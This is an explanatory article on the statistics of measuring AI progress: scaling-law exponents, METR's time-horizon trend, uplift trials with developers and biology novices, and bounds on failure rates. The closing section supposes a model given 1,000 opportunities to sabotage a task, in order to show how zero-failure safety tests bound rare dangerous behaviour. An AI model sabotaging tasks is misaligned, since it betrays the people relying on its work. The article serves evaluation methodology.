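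The disagreement with Cagnetta and colleagues is similar. Their formula closely matched the loss curves of models trained from scratch on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. In a more demanding test, the learning curves for different context lengths roughly fell on a single curve after rescaling by the two measured properties of the text, as the formula implies they should. But its exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 are well below both Chinchilla values. Liu and Gore suggest that the formula describes early training and that a steeper slope takes over later. A long training run on the same texts could test this, because the slope should steepen to about 1/3 if they are right and stay the same if the text alone determines it.

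The relation between the exponents for model size and data gives another test. Michaud and colleagues predict that the data exponent equals a/(1+a), where a is the exponent for parameters. Under both the dimension account and Liu and Gore's account, the two exponents are equal. When the exponents are small, the test can barely distinguish the two predictions. For example, if the parameter exponent is 0.083, the formula gives a data exponent of 0.077, which is only 0.006 lower. The exponents that Hoffmann's team published for Chinchilla are large enough for the test to be useful, and Michaud and colleagues noted that they were slightly closer to the formula than to equality.

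The corrected fit reverses that result. Under the simplest version of the frequency account, its parameter exponent of 0.35 implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted data exponent is 0.37. If the two fitted exponents are equally precise, the gap between 0.26 and 0.37 is almost five standard errors. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size separately, the data exponents mostly lay between 0.3 and 0.6 and averaged 0.41, also above 0.26. The Chinchilla data therefore count against this version of the frequency account, but they can't distinguish between the accounts that predict equal exponents. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also notes that the exponents in published results look closer to equal, and offers a "domino" model of skill learning that predicts equal exponents.

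### Ten tokens, all of which must be right

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities "emergent" if larger language models had them and smaller ones lacked them. On tasks such as arithmetic, scores stayed near zero or chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring method could produce this pattern. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, instead of by whether the whole answer was right, the sudden gains became gradual.

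Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as right only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p^10. Now suppose p rises steadily from 50% to 90% across five models of increasing size.

| Accuracy per token | Share of answers fully right | Chance that a 100-question test shows zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 91% |
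| 60% | 0.6% | 55% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 6% |
| 80% | 10.7% | almost zero |
| 90% | 34.9% | almost zero |

An evaluator would probably see scores near zero for the first few models and then a jump. The ability may have improved steadily, or it may have appeared at the fourth model. The early scores are consistent with both theories, because Wilson's 95% interval for a score of 0 out of 100 runs from 0% to 3.7%, which corresponds to a per-token accuracy anywhere from 0% to 72%.

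Scoring each token separately solves this problem without any new questions. The 100 answers contain 1,000 tokens, so the gap between 50% and 60% per-token accuracy is about 4.5 standard errors. Whole-answer scoring would need about 2,100 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the same improvement.

The assumption that errors are independent also needs checking. If a model has either learned a method or not, it might get half the answers entirely right and half entirely wrong, and so score 50% on both measures. An evaluator who reports both scores can see whether p^10 describes the errors.

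Even with finer scoring, the rise from 0.1% to 35% matters to anyone who needs complete answers, because a program with one wrong token may not run. But someone who had tracked the smaller models' per-token accuracy, instead of seeing only zeros for complete answers, could have predicted the jump.

### Gains that stay abrupt

All-or-nothing scoring can't explain every sudden gain, because some remain under a continuous score. Michaud and colleagues built a task with 500 subtasks, each of which is to tell whether three particular binary digits contain an odd or even number of ones. They measured loss, which reflects small improvements in the predicted probabilities. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times for different subtasks, so the average loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law.

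Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of Pythia models of several sizes on each of about 10 million tokens of real text. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one size, but more often it fell gradually over several sizes. They suggest that the loss drops abruptly on tokens that depend on a single skill and gradually on tokens that depend on many. They also acknowledge that learning might be a smooth process without separate skills, and a smooth average loss is consistent with either theory.

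Even the abrupt drops could be due to chance, because there was only one training run at each size and a lucky seed could have produced an apparent jump. Michaud and colleagues propose training several seeds per size and checking whether the average loss falls smoothly. But the average will also look gradual if each run acquires the skill suddenly at a slightly different size. Looking at the individual runs would be more informative. If the gain is sudden, some runs around the critical size should have the skill and others should lack it, with few in between, whereas a gradual gain should shift all the runs together.

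A theory that predicts where a jump will happen is easier to prove wrong than one that explains it afterwards. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes artificial data that follow nested rules, somewhat like a grammar. The learning curve is S-shaped, and its steepest part comes at about v × m^L training examples, where v is the number of symbols, m is the number of rules for each symbol and L is the number of levels. Each extra level should therefore multiply the data needed by m, and experiments with deep image-recognition networks confirmed the predicted scaling.

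Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting a language model's ability from how often the skill behind it helps to predict text. Their current estimates of skill frequency are not good enough to do this reliably.

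## Trends in the length of tasks AI systems can finish

Nobody can yet reliably forecast when a model will gain a particular ability, so many forecasters extrapolate from models already released. The best-known trend comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. They measured a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it has a 50% chance of finishing. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, and the model itself usually works several times faster.

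Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is exponential growth. A rival hypothesis is that each doubling comes sooner than the last, making growth faster than exponential. Both hypotheses fit most of the published horizons, but the dates they predict for AI systems being able to finish very large projects differ by years.

### From timed attempts to a trend line

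METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no reliable time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. The agent attempts each task about six times, and each attempt passes or fails.

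For each model, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). In the original study, the 80% horizon was about one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86.

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on tasks of one length affect the estimates for other lengths. Kwa's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall if the model gets better at the tasks it solves only 20% of the time.

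The error band comes from a bootstrap, which Barry (2026) describes in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. A program draws at random, with repeats allowed, from about 80 families of similar tasks, then from the tasks in each family, then from the attempts at each task. It then refits the curve and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the band. To get the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

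### Too few tasks that are hard enough

In February 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% band from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that band is more than 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. METR was then estimating that the horizon of recent models doubled every 131 days, and at that rate the band covers nearly 16 months of progress.

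The error bar on METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was wide because METR had few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. The test set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time.

The logistic curve can be used to estimate how many long tasks METR would need to distinguish a 12-hour horizon from a 24-hour one. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over an hour, which implies a slope (β) of about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a 12-hour horizon should solve 46% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 24-hour horizon should solve 56%. METR would need about 110 independent 16-hour tasks to have an even chance of getting results that favor the correct horizon by 10 to 1. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

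Repeated attempts at a task often add little information, because a model usually passes every time or fails every time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

When a horizon lies so near the end of the test set, more successes on easy tasks can lower it. Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper and cross 50% at a shorter task length.

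A handful of tasks can also move the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* noted that the earlier test set had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the best models, so one or two extra successes could raise a horizon significantly. When Barry excluded METR's public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all the drop came from excluding RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. The model might have seen these tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar tasks elsewhere. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

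### A revision with overlapping tasks

METR had revised its test set in January 2026, adding 73 tasks and removing 15, and had also moved to different software for running the tests. METR published old and new horizons side by side. These are some of them, in minutes, with 95% bands:

| Model | Change | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
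| GPT-5 | +55% | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| o3 | +29% | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-4 0314 | −35% | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 1106 | −57% | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |

METR noted that the new estimates generally fell within the old error bars. This is true of six of the seven models with both old and new estimates in its table, and the new estimate for GPT-4 1106 falls just outside.

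Falling within the old error bands was a very easy test for the new estimates to pass. The bands describe how much an estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but 155 of the 228 tasks in the new set came from the old one. If every task counted equally, the difference between the old and new estimates would have a standard error only 0.62 times that of the old estimate, and a new estimate would fall outside the old band by chance about once in 600 times.

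By that calculation, the revision changed some horizons by more than chance would explain. GPT-5's horizon rose by only 1.2 times its old standard error, but by about twice the standard error of the difference. GPT-4 1106's horizon fell by nearly four times the standard error of the difference. The calculation is rough, because tasks near a model's horizon affect its estimate most, but it supports METR's view that the new tasks probably have a somewhat different distribution of difficulty. The new software also explains some of the change. On the old tasks, switching software lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, although METR found that the switch made little difference overall.

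Since older models' horizons fell and newer ones' rose, the revision made recent growth look faster:

| Models included | Old doubling time | New doubling time | New growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row hardly tests the revision, because METR didn't re-measure any model from before 2023.

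If growth had been exponential all along, the three new doubling times should agree apart from noise. Instead, they get shorter as the starting date gets later. Growth may be continually accelerating, or it may have sped up once, around 2024, and been exponential since. The speed-up may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. It also notes that METR's first hint of acceleration, in 2025, depended on only six data points.

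### Four shapes of growth

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits four growth curves to METR's January data. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the students are AI models and the questions are tasks. METR's method doesn't model differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length.

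Moss let ability rise in a straight line, as a quadratic curve, as a power law or towards a ceiling. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon, and the quadratic curve means faster-than-exponential growth. All four predicted left-out results about equally well. Their forecasts were much less alike:

| Growth in ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
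|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| With a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

The dates are averages, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. Moss uses 125 years of human work because some forecasters treat it as the point at which AI could take over programming. Going from one month to 125 years takes 10.6 doublings, or nearly four years at Moss's estimate of 4.3 months per doubling. On the quadratic curve, the same increase takes about two years. As with near-optimal fits of scaling laws, the curves agree within the range of the data but diverge beyond it.

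Kwa replied that METR had data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and expected the quadratic and ceiling curves to fit the earlier models badly. Moss refitted all four shapes to the full data. The largest gap between their prediction scores shrank from about six points to about three, so the longer record did not help distinguish them. It also showed a kink at about the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which no single smooth curve followed well. Moss thinks it is probably better to leave out the older models, since they reveal little about current growth. But that also removes the evidence that the growth rate has changed before.

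Moss also tried a curve in which ability becomes infinite on a particular date. The fitted date stayed very close to the initial assumption, so METR's results contained almost no information about that date.

The objection to the ceiling curve rests mostly on prior plausibility. METR rejects such curves because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Both are reasons not to forecast with a ceiling curve, but they don't show that there is no ceiling.

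Forecasts that commit to particular numbers are easier to test. AI 2027, a widely read scenario from 2025, included a faster-than-exponential curve that put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes in August, and called this strong evidence against the curve. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was little more than an hour the following February, which supported the commenter's view. These results count against only that curve, since Moss found that a quadratic curve with milder acceleration fits them.

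### Other curves and uncertain human times

Barry tried about a dozen other ways of relating success to task length, including curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare them, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted its results from the rest. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model mostly adds noise.

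The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of experts' estimates are within a factor of four. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose length METR overestimated, which would make the newest models' horizons too long. Barry simulated adding more noise to the times, then extrapolated back to zero noise. Correcting for the existing noise would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by roughly 25% to 40%, although Barry warns against relying on those figures.

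Even after these changes, the horizon stays within METR's wide band. But most of them lower the 50% horizons of the newest models, so their effects don't cancel out. For Opus 4.6, a 36% reduction equals about 12 weeks of progress at the January rate. If the older horizons stayed the same, the reduction would also make the trend less steep.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) questions the assumption that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. The paper fits a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The curve is almost flat for tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

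Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. On average, their curves beat the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. METR had tried flexible curves without success, probably because it fitted a separate one to each model. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one shape to all the models, which makes the curves less likely to fit noise.

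Most of their improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. Their work therefore affects the history of the trend more than it affects the latest estimates, and they don't dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially.

The 80% horizon depends far more on the analysis. METR's figure was 42 minutes for what was apparently Claude Opus 4.5. Moss's statistical model gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 5 minutes for a task picked at random, because unusually hard tasks pull the success rate down. A statistician who works with METR used the same random-task definition in another statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Moss included tasks whose lengths were only estimates, so errors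 in those estimates counted as real differences in difficulty.

### Why the doubling time is more stable

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in how long people take to finish the tasks when estimating AI time horizons and their trend. This made the horizons' uncertainty bands 14% wider. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

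If every task really takes people 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every horizon is 2.3 times too short. On a logarithmic scale, correcting this would raise every point by the same distance without changing the slope. The error equals 1.2 doublings, so at the January rate, models would reach any given length about five months earlier.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test. The recorded times for the longest tasks would then be shorter than an average professional would need. If recorded times grew only as the 0.9 power of typical times, the true doubling time would be 10% shorter than the measured one. METR could check this by having the same people attempt both easy and hard tasks.

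A second benchmark somewhat supports the trend. *WeirdML time horizons* found a doubling time of about five months on a set of machine-learning problems. Language models estimated how long the problems would take humans, and where the benchmark's creator could check these estimates, they seemed too long. The creator trusts the trend much more than the horizons themselves, which is reasonable if the language models overestimate the times for long and short tasks by the same factor.

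### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR's latest results come from a new task set that includes much longer tasks, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

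The new doubling time is about 110 days, within January's range of 107 to 161 days for models since 2023. It is therefore consistent with either steady exponential growth since 2023 or mild acceleration.

The length itself is more informative. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. Starting from there, the three doubling times METR published in January predict these horizons a year later:

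| Doubling time | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 19 hours |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 37 hours |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 93 hours |

If "a working week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, with the factor-of-two band that Barry describes as common, the result favours the middle prediction over the slow one by about 8 to 1 and over the fast one by about 16 to 1. If the starting horizon is equally uncertain, those ratios fall to roughly 3 to 1 and 4 to 1. A year of growth was almost enough to separate the three rates, and a second year would double the gap between their predictions on a logarithmic scale.

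The same reasoning shows when METR could hope to distinguish exponential from faster-than-exponential growth. Moss's quadratic curve reaches a horizon of one month, on average, in November 2027. The straight line gets there ten months later, so its prediction for November 2027 is only a fifth as long. With a factor-of-two band, the two averages are 4.5 standard errors apart, well above the 3.15 needed for an 80% chance of reaching 10 to 1. In practice the test will be weaker, because both curves have adjustable parameters and neither makes one exact prediction. METR would also need enough month-long tasks to keep the band that narrow.

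Cotra's forecasts show how quickly one measurement with wide error bars can change expectations. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. After Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours, Cotra guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally and had other evidence, including agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler. A horizon of about a work week in November would be at the upper edge of the first forecast's range and well below the second forecast.

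The longer tasks still leave some doubt about what the trend covers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, and companies can train models more easily on such tasks. Rapid growth on them is compatible with either rapid growth in general ability or much slower growth in judgement.

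### Exponential on what scale?

Any steadily rising quantity can be plotted as a straight line on a suitably chosen scale. A comment under *How to game the METR plot* objects to the trend on this basis, arguing that METR assumes the logarithm of task length is the natural measure of competence and then finds that competence grows linearly.

The objection applies to the claim that ability itself is growing exponentially, because ability has no agreed unit. It doesn't apply to forecasts about hours of human work, such as "In a year, models will finish tasks seven times as long," which people can check without settling what competence is.

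The logistic curve can describe the same trend without using hours. If β is 0.6 and the horizon grows 6.9 times a year, the odds of success on any given task multiply by 6.9^0.6, or 3.2, every year. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a task, its successors would have chances of about 26%, 53% and 78% over the next three years. This looks like steady improvement, though the same growth looks explosive when measured in hours.

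Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting ability directly when the link between time and difficulty is in doubt. After rescaling, their ability scores match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. METR's method may therefore measure ability quite well but convert it into hours less accurately.

That conversion becomes more important as tasks get longer. Nobody knows how difficulty changes for tasks longer than about 30 hours. Cotra points out that people can rarely divide a one-hour debugging job, but usually split a year-long project into many pieces. If AI agents can do the same, a model that reliably finishes 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a large project well is itself a long and difficult task.

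If each doubling of task length beyond one working week added only half as much difficulty as it does for shorter tasks, a model whose ability kept improving at the same rate would double its time horizon in half the time. Growth in the horizon would speed up even though progress in AI had not. A faster-than-exponential curve could therefore reflect either accelerating research or easily divisible tasks. To tell them apart, METR could track the odds of success on a fixed set of tasks. Those odds should grow faster each year if research is accelerating, and at a constant rate if only the relationship between task length and difficulty has changed.

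One of Cotra's colleagues suggests measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the hours one person would need. Very long projects would then have much shorter measured lengths, and the same models would show slower growth in the length of tasks they can finish.

### Evidence from inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish data on how well their models do their own employees' work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these data contradict the popular forecasts. Naam converts scores on a general capability index into METR-style horizons and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the ratios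 are 33 and 41.

Gaps that large matter to anyone who reads METR's horizon as the length of job an AI can take over. METR warns against that reading, because its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and agents do worse on messier work. But if the ratio between the benchmark and workplace horizons stayed at 33, or about five doublings, both would grow at the same exponential rate, and at recent rates the workplace would trail the benchmark by about a year and a half.

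Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This evidence is more relevant because it concerns the slope. But four months is only about one doubling on METR's trend, so the comparison depends on detecting a factor of two. Employees may also give better models harder work, which would hold down the measured horizon even as the models improved.

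One criticism Naam discusses is that some workplace tasks may be impossible for any model. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model needs to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the slope in METR's original study, that alone would cut the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length, and if 20% were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. A fairer comparison would take a fixed sample of past work, record how long employees needed for each task, and run every new model on it. METR's trials with developers address the more practical question of whether AI speeds up their work.

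Other company data seem to support the opposite conclusion. METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated AI progress there at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. In response, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast of AI systems that could replace all of a company's human researchers to 2027.

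Outsiders cannot easily check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. One published chart plots a capability index for successive Anthropic models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it and found that a single jump, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also matched the points well. METR had argued only against a jump with no change in slope. The index has no natural unit, so whether progress is "twice as fast" depends on which steps along the index are treated as equal.

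*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates two conclusions people have drawn from the assessment. Davidson considers the evidence strong that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderate that progress will then keep accelerating by itself. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop AI labour from helping much, but the same shortage could still slow progress later.

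## Inconclusive trials with people and safety tests with few failures

Trials with people are usually much smaller than benchmarks, and many find "no significant difference" between those who used AI and those who didn't. Dienes (2014) argues in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* that such a result can mean either that the data support the null hypothesis of no effect over a theory that predicted one, or that the data are too insensitive to distinguish the two. A high p-value doesn't show which is the case, though readers often take it to mean that AI made no difference.

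Dienes simulated an experiment many times, with a true effect of 10 units and a 50% chance of detecting it in each run. One run gave a p-value of 0.028 and the next gave 0.817, although they differed only by chance. In every run that missed the effect, the 95% interval contained both 0 and 10.

Even a study with high planned power can be insensitive. *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing* (Dienes and Mclatchie, 2017) describes an experiment in which people who recalled behaving unethically judged a room to be 13.3 watts darker than those who recalled behaving ethically. Other researchers repeated it with 121 people, enough for more than 90% power, and found a difference of 5.5 watts (p = 0.87). But the standard error was about 32 watts, compared with about 5 in the original study. With that much noise, the theory that there is an effect and the theory that there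 is none predict nearly the same range of results, so the Bayes factor is close to 1.

Another replication, with 861 people, tested whether holding something warm makes people more generous. The result was also not statistically significant (p = 0.062), but the data favoured no effect over a theory based on the original finding by about 25 to 1.

To claim that there is no meaningful effect, a researcher has to say how large a meaningful effect would be. In equivalence testing, the researcher sets a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within it. For depression treatments, the conventional margin is three points on the Hamilton scale. If the interval for a new treatment runs from −1 to 2 points, the trial has excluded every effect large enough to matter. If it runs from −1 to 5, the trial is inconclusive. When only an increase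 would matter, as with most dangers, only the upper end has to fall below the margin. Dienes warns that the smallest interesting effect may be the hardest part of a theory's predictions to specify.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to produce a virus. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 who could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless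 virus.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This result is consistent with AI help making no difference, doubling the number of novices who finish, or halving it. The data favour no difference over a doubling by only about 3 to 1. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of 2.15, which also lies inside the interval.

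The result is more informative when measured in percentage points. The AI group's completion rate has a Wilson interval of about 2% to 13%, which rules out both the planned 40.4% and the 27% that experts and experienced forecasters had predicted. The difference between the groups has an interval of roughly −10 to +7 points. The trial therefore excludes a dangerous increase if the threshold for danger is 10 points, but not if it is a doubling.

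The right margin depends on the danger. The trial is reassuring if the worry is that these models would let almost any beginner do the work. But if the worry is how many will succeed out of a large number who try, the ratio matters more, because going from 6% to 12% would double the number who succeed. If AI really made no difference, a trial would need about 520 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, nearly seven times as many as this one had.

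Hong and colleagues got more information from the same participants by looking at partial progress. They afterwards fitted a statistical model to all five of the trial's tasks. It estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059).

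The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These comparisons overlap heavily because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than independent results would be. An analysis that allowed for this overlap estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. On balance, the trial slightly supports a modest benefit, which readers could miss if they saw only "no significant difference".

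It is also unclear why the benefit was so small when the same models did very well on biology benchmarks. The models may have been poor at teaching physical skills, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The novices may instead not have known how to get good answers, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Heavier users did no better, which is weak evidence against the second explanation, though they may not have used the models well. Adding a third group trained for weeks in prompting the models would help distinguish the two explanations. We can't infer much from either explanation about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable than any in the trial.

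### Developers who would not work without AI

METR's first trial with software developers did find a statistically significant slowdown from AI, which few people expected. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) tested experienced programmers on their own projects between February and June 2025, randomly allowing or forbidding AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. That interval includes slowdowns as different as 5% and 35%, but it excludes any time savings for these developers and tools.

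Surveys about the same period conflict with the trial. Respondents to METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. They were not the developers in the trial, and they were estimating value rather than speed. The difference between value and speed doesn't explain the conflict, though, because METR expects gains in speed to be larger than gains in value.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports the results separately for the 10 developers who returned and the 47 who were new:

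| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. For the returning developers, AI might have made no difference or might have cut the time by more than a third. The interval for the new developers is much narrower, and would pass an equivalence test that counts only changes of 20% or more as meaningful.

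METR nevertheless calls its data an unreliable signal, because AI had become so popular that some developers refused to take part. They didn't want to do half of their work without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Leaving out a few tasks can greatly change a trial's result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 10 hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16%. If the developer holds back the tenth task, the trial finds no saving. Adding more developers who do the same would narrow the interval around zero. An equivalence test can only rule out effects on the people and tasks included in the trial.

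METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Others were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the slowest ones, the average time without AI would look too short. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates, but regards the data as "only very weak evidence" of how much larger.

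For the returning developers, the change from +19% to −18% is about 2.3 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent, which is some evidence of improvement. But these developers and the tasks they submitted weren't selected at random, so the comparison between years lacks the protection against bias that randomisation gives within each year.

METR is considering several other designs. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but those tasks might not resemble their real work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also make them less likely to hold tasks back, but even more people might refuse to join, and the test would be less sensitive. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules.

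### No failures in a thousand trials

Evaluators who test a model for rare, dangerous behaviour often see no failures. Suppose a model has 1,000 opportunities to sabotage a task and never does. The standard error formula gives zero, as it does for any perfect score, so the evaluators need another way to calculate the uncertainty.

If the model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate that would make this probability 5%:

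(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the model's failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. With one failure in n trials, the upper bound would be about 4.7/n, and with two it would be 6.3/n.

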